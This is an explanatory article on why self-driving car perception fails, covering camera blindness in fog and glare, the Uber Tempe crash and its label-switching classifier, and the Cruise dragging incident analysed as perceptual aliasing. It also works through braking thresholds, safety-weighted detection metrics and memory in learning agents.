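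The driver's expectations also matter. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. Its July letter lists public statements that could encourage this misunderstanding. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A footnote on Tesla's website does state that the system requires active supervision.

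### Handing over or slowing down

Relying on the driver can be reasonable, because a person can lower a sun visor or move their head, and may infer from distant brake lights that something is wrong. In glare, the driver may therefore see a vehicle that the camera has lost. In thick fog or dust, however, the driver may see no better than the camera, and handing over control then mostly adds delay.

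Besides warning the driver, the car could slow down by itself as soon as it detects the impairment. In the motorway example, suppose it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during the 2.5 seconds the driver takes to respond. By the time the driver brakes hard, the speed is 25 m/s rather than 30, and the distance from alert to standstill falls from 139 to 113 metres.

The difference is larger if the car can also do the final braking. Suppose the cameras can still reliably detect a vehicle 50 metres ahead. A car that begins braking half a second after detecting it can travel at up to 83 km/h and stop in time. If the car has to wait 2.5 seconds for a driver who also first sees the vehicle at 50 metres, the limit is 51 km/h. Both calculations require a monitor that can estimate the remaining range, because the car cannot work out a safe speed from a "degraded" signal alone.

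Slowing has its own dangers, especially when the drivers behind are in the same fog, but needless slowing may be less serious than it sounds. On the day of its July letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. This gives some support to slowing gently on uncertain evidence, since the car can speed up again within seconds if the view clears, but much less to braking hard in dense fog. NHTSA has also asked Tesla what it did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses.

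A driverless taxi has nobody to hand over to, so its operator has to choose between slowing, stopping and staying off the road. Tesla has partly chosen to stay off the road. Musk said in October that pets, which are hard to see at night, were limiting the company's Robotaxi service after dark (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Restricting the hours works for darkness because the operator knows when it will come, but a dust cloud can appear mid-trip.

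### Cameras alone or several sensors

Lambert argues that lidar and radar can handle the problem of pets. Tesla's critics have made similar arguments since the company dropped radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla's own engineers warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes. Electrek is a persistent critic of Tesla, but it also published messages in which Musk defended relying on cameras. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise", and that pure vision would therefore be safer.

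Extra information can hurt a system that gives it the wrong weight, although it should never hurt one that can ignore it. Suppose a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to a vehicle with a typical error of 2 metres, their errors are independent, and the software averages the two estimates. The typical error falls to 1.4 metres. If the radar's error is really 5 metres and the software still averages the two, the combined error is 2.7 metres, worse than the camera alone. A crude radar that reports bridges as obstacles could also make the car brake for no reason. Cameras alone are also cheaper, and Tesla's supporters point out that people drive by sight.

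The same arithmetic is an argument against relying on cameras alone in bad weather. If fog raises the camera's error but not the radar's, software that knows this can rely more on the radar, whereas a car with only cameras has no other sensor to use. In the same messages, Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radars are now widely available. If so, Musk's stated reason for leaving out radar is much weaker, although price and the difficulty of combining sensors remain obstacles.

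Few public tests compare the two approaches, and they are not very rigorous. In one that drew wide attention in March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla and a car fitted with Luminar lidar towards a child-sized dummy. Both cars stopped when bright lights shone towards them from behind the dummy. In thick artificial fog and in heavy sprayed water, the lidar car stopped and the Tesla hit the dummy. The Tesla was using Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system. A handful of staged runs cannot establish a failure rate for either design.

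Tesla may hold better evidence. During the first stage of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar caught hazards that cameras missed, but the title is weak support for that conclusion. NHTSA asked Tesla for the test records and internal discussions behind the document by 23 September.

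The agency has not alleged that leaving out radar is itself a defect. In principle, Tesla could meet the agency's complaint with a camera-only car that detected when it could not see and warned the driver in time. Such a car would be safer than one that drives on at full speed, but it would still have to slow down or hand over to the driver in conditions where a car with a working radar might be able to continue.

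## What happens when a hazard is detected but misclassified?

A self-driving car with working sensors and a clear view can still hit a person it has detected, because a wrong label can lead its software to predict the person's path incorrectly.

The best-documented example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) while an Uber employee in the driver's seat supervised. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the labels the software gave her:

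| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
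| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, known as its tracking history. The label supplied a goal. For example, the software predicted that a vehicle in a lane would keep travelling along it. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new.

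Estimating speed takes at least two positions, so after most changes of label the software predicted that the woman would stay still. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. She was actually walking across the road from left to right. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking.

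The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, which triggered a feature called action suppression. This feature held back braking for one second, unless the supervisor took over sooner, while the software checked whether the hazard was real. The software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

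### Was there time to stop?

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 39 metres to stop, assuming the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used in earlier examples. Uber's car was about 107 metres away when its radar first detected the woman. It came within 39 metres of the point of impact only about 2 seconds before the crash.

Uber's software limited braking more strictly than this calculation assumes. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. That raises the stopping distance to about 52 metres. Even so, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.7 seconds before impact, almost three seconds after the first detection.

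By 3.9 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting the woman for 1.3 seconds, and the car was still 74 metres away. In the remaining time she crossed the left lane and about half of the right one, roughly 6 metres, at a brisk walking pace. Software that had kept her earlier positions could simply have extended them in a straight line to predict that she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

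### The classifier's error and Uber's design choices

A person pushing a bicycle at night, seen from the side, is difficult for a classifier to identify. The NTSB accepts that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, and mainly criticises how Uber managed that limitation. Uber's operators said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company covered such crossings in training. Yet the goals its software could assign to a pedestrian did not include crossing mid-block. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

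The braking rules also removed a chance to make the crash less severe, because the software would not brake hard if doing so could only reduce the speed of impact. Suppose the car had braked at 7 m/s² half a second after predicting the collision, with no limit on how quickly the braking built up. It would have hit the woman at about 50 km/h instead of 63. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a formula from an analysis of real crashes for the probability that a pedestrian dies:

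P = 1 / (1 + exp(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

V is the car's speed in km/h and A is the pedestrian's age. For a 49-year-old, the formula gives about 32% at 63 km/h and 7% at 50 km/h. It describes an average over many crashes and can't be used to determine what would have happened in this one, but a 13 km/h reduction is clearly worthwhile.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walk. The car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and in 17 of the variations this gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so this is close to a best case. However, Thatcham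 Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber relied on the supervisor to handle emergencies, but its system didn't alert her when one began. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

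### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's history when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car again, and limited its tests to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms at that speed. This is weak evidence about how the changes would work at 45 mph.

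The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version labelled the woman correctly when the car was about 88 metres away, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules, because the label was also correct. A more informative test would have combined the new rules with the old, unstable labels.

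### How sure should a car be before it brakes?

Uber's software acted on a single label at a time, although a classifier normally produces a probability for each possible label. A better approach is to combine those probabilities with the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the car will hit something unless it brakes. Call the cost of braking for nothing C_false and the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard C_miss. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p)C_false. If it carries on, its expected cost is pC_miss. Braking is the better choice when

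pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore brake even when it is 99.8% sure that there is no danger. The formula for this threshold assumes that braking fully prevents the harm and has no downside when the hazard is real.

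Suppose a classifier gives an object beside the car's lane a 55% probability of being a vehicle, 30% of being something unknown, 12% of being a bicycle and 3% of being a pedestrian. Suppose also that the chance of moving into the car's path is 0.05% for a vehicle, 1% for an unknown object, 2% for a bicycle and 50% for a pedestrian. Weighting each chance by the probability of its label gives a total risk of about 2.1%, which is 20 times the threshold. Most of that risk comes from the pedestrian label, even though it is the least likely. Software that kept only the most likely label, "vehicle", would put the risk at 0.05% and drive on.

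### Why designers still worry about false alarms

A 0.1% threshold would make a car very unpleasant to ride in. If the car's probabilities are accurate, about 999 of every 1,000 stops for objects at that threshold will be unnecessary. A car that met ten such objects a day would brake hard for all of them and need to only about once every hundred days. Engineers would see the needless stops on every test drive, but they might test for years before a missed hazard killed somebody.

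Needless braking can also cause crashes. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but Uber said it had introduced action suppression because of concerns about false alarms. A false alarm is more dangerous when another car is following closely. If a miss is then only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the object in the example would barely exceed it.

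Probabilities this small are also hard to check. Engineers need many thousands of comparable cases to find out whether events rated at 0.1% happen once in a thousand times. A classifier that is slightly overconfident might give a pedestrian a probability of 0.01% when the true figure is 1%, and no choice of costs will correct that.

Designers can avoid some of this conflict by having the car brake gently first. Suppose gentle braking is a tenth as bad as a needless hard stop and prevents half the expected harm. If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the threshold for gentle braking is 0.1/(0.1 + 500), or about 0.02%. The car can then brake gently on very weak evidence and brake hard only on stronger evidence.

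Waiting for more information can also be sensible if it leaves enough time to stop. In Tempe, the car could have waited almost three seconds for more information and still have stopped. Action suppression introduced a one-second wait only after that time had run out, and during that second no amount of evidence could make the software brake.

### Measuring the errors that matter

Developers often choose between detectors by their average accuracy. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. The F1 score combines the two, and mean average precision (mAP) summarises both across confidence levels and object types. These scores generally give every object the same weight. A detector that finds 19 of 20 objects has a recall of 95%, whether it missed a parked car far behind or a person directly ahead.

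Gamerdinger and colleagues' object safety score weights each miss by how close the object is to a collision and how badly someone could be hurt, counting the worst miss 16 times as heavily as an ordinary one. In one simulated scene, the software failed to detect a car approaching from the left. As the two cars converged, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 159 crash scenarios, F1 averaged 0.97 and the safety score averaged 0.70, with a minimum of 0.02. The researchers used an artificial sensor model that they could adjust to produce dangerous misses, so their results show that the two scores can diverge, but not how often they do with real detectors.

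*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a safety-weighted score can predict crashes. In simulated driving, the correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for NDS, a broader score used with the nuScenes driving dataset. It was 0.93 for the average of NDS and a measure of whether the box predicted around an object covers it from the car's viewpoint and is no farther away than the object. If the box is too far away, the planner will overestimate how much room the car has.

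The same idea can guide training. Liao and colleagues retrained an end-to-end driving model called SparseDrive, giving extra weight to whichever side of each object was nearest the car. Its collision rate fell by about 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who looked only at the detection score would have chosen the version with more collisions.

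This test used recorded traffic, which cannot react to the model. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines whether scores from recorded data predict performance in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. The distance between a model's planned path and a human driver's path did not reliably predict simulator performance. One of the models that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which includes collision checks, was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The reduction in SparseDrive's collisions is therefore promising, but it needs to be confirmed in a test where the traffic responds.

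A single safety score can still hide the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Kaul and colleagues compared how well three systems detected cars in the nuScenes data. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, reported 3,440 cars that weren't there, while the two lidar-only systems each reported more than 36,000. But BEVFusion also missed the most real cars, and its misses had the greatest total braking demand. All three systems used the same confidence cutoff, so a different cutoff might change the ranking. About 90% of the misses rated critical on this data involved cars outside the vehicle's path. The researchers recommend using the measures to find cases to investigate, not to certify that a car is safe.

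Scores like these mostly measure where objects are and whether the system found them. They do not directly measure how often an object's label changes as the system follows it, and changing labels were the problem in Tempe. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), which deals with recognising animals in video, suggests measuring this frequency, called the label flip rate. Developers could apply this to driving, preferably giving extra weight to changes that alter the predicted path.

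### Keeping the history when the label changes

The most direct remedy, which Uber adopted, is to separate an object's identity from its label. A tracker can match each new detection to an existing object by position and motion, and treat the label as an attribute that may change. The woman in Tempe would then have remained one object with a steady sideways speed.

According to *CLIFT* (2026), most 3D trackers still link detections made separately in each frame, and the rules for when to start, keep or end a track can matter more than the matching method. A track can break even when the label is stable, for instance if the detector briefly loses the object, as in the lidar-attack experiments described earlier.

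A tracker can also steady the label by combining the classifier's probabilities over many frames. This works well for random errors but can make a consistent error worse. Suppose something about a person pushing a bicycle makes the classifier favour "vehicle" over "pedestrian" by 2 to 1 in every frame. If the software treats ten frames as independent evidence and multiplies the odds, it will favour "vehicle" by 1,024 to 1. The wildlife study warns of this effect, particularly for rare categories. Because a stable label can still be wrong, the motion estimate should not depend on it.

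Using fewer categories may also help. *SAM2MOT* (2025) reports better tracking scores on a driving dataset with three categories than with eight. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, since confusing two types of vehicle no longer counts as an error once they share a category. But that confusion often doesn't affect whether the car should brake.

### Detecting occupied space without a label

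Another approach is to detect obstacles without first classifying them. An occupancy model divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which contain something solid. The planner can then avoid a fallen ladder or an escaped horse even if the training data had no category for either.

Many occupancy models also label the cells, which can bring back the original problem. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) argues that existing models of this kind struggle with objects outside their training categories, and adds a component to detect them. *TriO* (2026) describes a model that learns occupancy without human-provided labels, with examples that include animals, construction vehicles and a person on a scooter. In some scenes with uncommon obstacles, the model succeeded where models that search images for a text description failed, even when the researchers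 gave those models the correct description. These selected scenes cannot establish a failure rate, but they suggest that a detector can find an object without having a name for it.

A map of occupied cells would not have been enough to prevent the Tempe crash. The lidar detected something solid 5.2 seconds before impact, but the map would have correctly shown the car's own lane as empty. The missing information was that the object was moving towards that lane. An occupancy model also has to estimate motion, and some do this by predicting how the contents of each cell will move.

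Labels also remain useful for avoiding false alarms. A drifting plastic bag and a small child might fill similar cells and move at similar speeds, but the car should brake much harder for the child. Without labels, the planner has to treat them alike.

### What should a car assume about an unknown object?

Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary, which is reasonable for a traffic cone but dangerous for a person. The opposite extreme is to treat every unknown object as if it might move in any direction. Suppose an unidentified object is 5 metres to the side of the car's path and could move at 2.8 m/s, the speed used earlier for a running child. It could reach the path in 1.8 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 39 metres to stop, a distance it covers in nearly 2 seconds at that speed. The car would therefore have to slow down for every unidentified bin or bush within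 5 metres of its path.

The same problem arises with hidden road users, where *Don't double it* (2026) warns that such caution can leave a car stuck in dense traffic or make it dangerously unpredictable. A more practical default is to assume that an unknown object will keep the speed and direction the car has measured, with a margin for error that grows with time. The car could drive normally past a bin that has not moved for several seconds, but would slow for an unidentified object crossing the next lane at walking pace. This rule would have worked in Tempe, provided the software had also kept the woman's tracking history.

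The rule is less reliable for a person standing at the kerb, whose past movement gives little warning of a sudden step into the road. If the object might be a pedestrian, the agent should leave a wider margin, even when another label is more likely. Stopping or pulling over is also not always the cautious choice. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi tried to pull over after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

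## What happens when a safe and a dangerous situation look the same?

In the San Francisco crash, Cruise's software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. It relied on data that placed her beside the car when she was underneath it. A wrong label would not have changed its response, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

This was a case of perceptual aliasing, where different states of the world look the same to the agent. Whitehead and Ballard introduced the term in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), a paper on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions work. Their program moved coloured blocks and could attend to only two objects at a time. It summarised each scene in 20 bits, and two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same 20 bits. Aliasing in this original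 sense occurs in the agent's internal representation, so it can happen even when the sensors could have distinguished the two states.

Aliasing is often harmless, and an agent that ignores irrelevant differences has less to learn. Aliasing causes trouble when two states that look the same need different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards and should back up only if a battery charger is behind it.

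Aliasing can also disrupt learning. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of seven positions leading to a goal worth 5,000 points, where the best policy is always to move right. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of the goal by 10%. The third position is then worth about 3,280 points, the fourth 3,645 and the sixth 4,500. If the third and sixth look identical, the agent gives both the same value in between, such as the average of 3,890. That is more than the fourth position is worth, so an agent there learns to turn back. In their analysis, an agent that started with the best policy would abandon that policy.

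### The limit on an agent without memory

Suppose a robot is leading people out of a burning building and reaches a junction. The east and west wings look identical from inside, but the exit is to the left in the east wing and to the right in the west wing. The fire is close behind, so waiting isn't safe. If the robot bases its choice only on what it observes at the junction, it must use the same rule in both wings.

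Call the two states A and B. Let a be the probability that the robot's rule picks a safe action in A, and b the probability that it picks a safe action in B. The observation is the same, so both probabilities come from the same distribution over actions. No action is safe in both states, so

a + b ≤ 1

The probabilities of failure are 1 − a and 1 − b, which add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. A robot that always turns the same way always fails in one of the wings, and tossing a coin only spreads the failures evenly between the two wings.

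In practice one state is usually much rarer than the other. If A occurs with probability q, the overall failure rate is

q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)

and it can never be lower than q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. If A occurs once in a thousand times, the best possible failure rate is 0.1%, and the robot achieves it by always choosing the action that suits B. It then fails every time A occurs. Training that rewards average success will push a memoryless agent towards this rule, and its 99.9% success rate will look excellent.

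A very small memory can remove the limit. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan describe a world with two states that look the same and two actions. The right action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong one brings a penalty of R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always repeats one action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step, while one that chooses at random averages zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and after at most one mistake it earns R every time.

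### How an agent can separate the two states

The robot in the burning building could find out which wing it is in by remembering a blue or red sign it passed on the way in, using a second sensor such as a compass, or looking a few metres down one corridor before choosing a route. Whitehead and Ballard took the last approach. Their program learned where to direct its attention before moving a block, but their method relied on each action always having the same result.

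Looking around is useful because it doesn't move the blocks. Other ways of gathering information change the world, and they are safe only if they do no harm in either state. A car could check whether something is trapped underneath it by rolling forward and measuring the resistance, but if a person is there, the test injures them.

Sometimes the robot's whole history is the same in both wings. Memory doesn't help then, because the proof above applies with the history in place of the observation. The robot needs an action that is acceptable in both states. If there isn't one, the only protection is to avoid reaching the junction.

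### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's utilities regulator, with parts of the technical report blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

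At about 9:30 pm, the driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman started across the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after first touching her.

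About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph before stopping for good.

The car moved because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software used its most recent tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then the car's body was hiding most of the woman from the lidar sensors. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, and the track did not match her real position. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact.

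The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

### Which evidence could have separated the two cases?

The lidar alone could hardly distinguish a woman under the car from a clear road with somebody beside the car, but the car as a whole had much more information. The times below are in seconds from the car's first contact with her.

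| Time | Evidence | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit a pedestrian whom the car was tracking, in view of a camera | Began to lose track of her within a second |
| −0.3 | Last correct identification of a pedestrian | Detected occupied space ahead and began to brake |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel ran over her and set off the anti-lock brakes | Kept to its diagnosis of a side impact |
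| 0 to 8.8 | A camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs | Detected the legs briefly but never tracked them |
| 3.8 | A wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement | Kept driving |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | Entered a fault mode and came to a stop |

The first four kinds of evidence were available before the car set off. The last two came from the car's movement, when it was already dragging her. They limited the harm, since Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. But the software stopped the car because it had detected a fault in the car's motion, and it never identified a trapped person.

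This was aliasing in Whitehead and Ballard's original sense. The car's sensors and history held enough information to separate the two cases, but the part of the software that chose the response used a summary that left most of it out. Another lidar on the roof would not have fixed that, but a simple rule might have. If the car has just hit something and a pedestrian has disappeared within a few metres of it, the software would assume that the pedestrian could be underneath.

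The same history could probably have prevented the Cruise car's first impact with the woman. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was doing 17.6 mph and was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², it needed a little over 8 metres to stop. The speeds in Exponent's report are therefore hard to reconcile with its claim that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted at that moment. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's, but not whether they conflicted with each other.

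### Staying still when in doubt

The proof about memoryless agents assumed that the two states share no safe action. After the Cruise crash, staying where it was would have been safe for the car in both states. If nobody had been underneath, waiting would have briefly blocked a lane. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after any detected collision.

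The braking threshold from the Tempe discussion leads to the same conclusion. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath it is below about 0.1%. A pedestrian was missing and the car had just recorded an impact, so no sensible estimate could have been that low.

A car that stays stopped after every bump can cause a second crash on a fast road, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for cars that stopped and blocked traffic or emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved too readily. But waiting a few seconds on a 25 mph street would have done little harm, and the car could still have pulled over once a person had checked the video.

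Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems. It described the defect as a risk that the car would pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report doesn't explain whether the new software was better at locating a person or just less likely to move the car. There is little evidence from the road either way, because Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the investigation.

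Cruise estimated that its original software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision by then was about 40% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate, so the crash is weak evidence for the higher rate. Even at the lower rate, a fleet that drove 200 million miles, about as far as Waymo's cars have gone, would have two such collisions on average.

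A similar situation arose in the same city in 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), an electric scooter rider ran into one of its stationary robotaxis and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move, but stopped without touching the rider. Carrier Management (2025) reports that Zoox recalled 270 vehicles for an update that improves the tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when somebody is close. The second measure protects a person even if the tracker gets their exact position wrong, as long as the software detects that somebody is near.

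### Forgotten and stale objects

Many learned agents carry information forward with a recurrent neural network. At each step the network combines its previous internal state with the new observation:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at time t, zₜ is the internal state and f is a function that the network learns in training. If the robot passes a blue sign, f can store that fact in z and copy it forward at every step until the junction, but it doesn't have to. Training strengthens a memory only if keeping it led to better results.

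An agent can forget a hazard that is still there, or keep an outdated record of one that has moved. The Cruise software did both within about three seconds. It lost track of a woman a few metres away, then diagnosed the collision from a track that no longer matched her position.

Both errors are easier to avoid if the software estimates separately whether a person exists and where they are. The longer a person is out of view, the less certain the software should be of their position, but being out of view is not in itself a reason to doubt that they exist.

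A missed detection, like the empty object list discussed earlier, is evidence of absence only if the sensors could have detected the person. Suppose a tracker assigns a 95% probability to a pedestrian being present, and its detector misses a visible pedestrian in half of all frames. If the misses are independent, ten in a row reduce the probability to about 2%, and dropping the person from the track list is reasonable. But if the car's own body is blocking the view, the detector would report nothing whether or not anyone was there, so ten misses carry no information and the probability should stay at 95%. A tracker that deletes every object after a fixed number of misses handles both cases the same way.

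The planner of Nyberg and colleagues, described earlier, already keeps track of people who walk behind an obstacle. The same method could treat the space under and close to the car as another unseen region. It is hard to decide when that space is clear again. If the car always assumed the pedestrian was still there, it might stay stopped long after they had walked away. If no sensor covers the space, the car needs other evidence, such as camera footage of the person leaving or confirmation from a human who has looked.

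### Detecting aliasing from value estimates that disagree

Engineers can add a memory once they know that an agent is confusing two states, but they may not know that it is. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't need a list of the true states. The test compares two estimates of the same value, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from some point onwards.

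The Monte Carlo method waits until the end of each attempt and averages the total rewards that followed an observation. One-step temporal difference learning, or TD(0), instead adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation. This shortcut is valid only if the next observation contains everything relevant to the future. A setting called λ moves between the two methods, from TD(0) at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo at λ = 1. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates at two settings:

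Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖

Q(λ) holds the estimated value of each action after each observation, and the double bars stand for an overall size, such as a root-mean-square average.

The T-maze, a standard test, works much like the burning building. The agent starts on a blue or red square and walks down a plain corridor to a junction. The goal is up if the first square was blue and down if it was red. Suppose the agent has no memory, goes up two-thirds of the time, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The Monte Carlo method gives a blue start a value of 2/3 and a red start 1/3. TD(0) passes the junction's value back along the corridor. Because the junction looks the same after either colour, its value is the average, 1/2, and both starting squares get that value too. The two methods therefore differ by 1/6 on each starting square, but the difference disappears if the agent remembers the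 colour.

An agent that went up exactly half the time would produce no discrepancy, because both methods would give 1/2. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a discrepancy in a given environment, almost every policy does. If each observation identifies the true state, the discrepancy is always zero.

The test misses the aliasing in some environments. In one, which the researchers call Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in a row and must go up only if they belong to the same family, such as red and pink. Neither colour alone indicates the right choice, so every observation has an expected reward of zero and both methods agree under every policy. Adding one bit of memory with random settings almost always revealed the aliasing.

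Minimising the discrepancy can also teach an agent what to remember. Allen and colleagues trained a recurrent network with two value estimates and penalised the difference between them. They tested it on Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover must find valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. Over 30 runs of each task, this network learned faster and finished with significantly better scores than both the same network without the penalty and an agent with no memory. In the larger RockSample task, the other agents learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved. The penalty made little difference on smaller standard problems, because the ordinary recurrent network already scored close to the best possible.

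These results come from games in which the agent could fail many thousands of times. Both value estimates depend on what the agent has experienced, and a car's training data may contain no case of a person trapped underneath. The two estimates would then match, and pulling over would look fine. To use the test for this hazard, engineers would first have to think of the hazard and put it into a simulator.

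## How do carmakers test for hazards that working sensors miss?

Carmakers have a formal procedure, called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), for anticipating dangerous situations on the road. It covers cases where every part of a car works as built but the car still does something dangerous.

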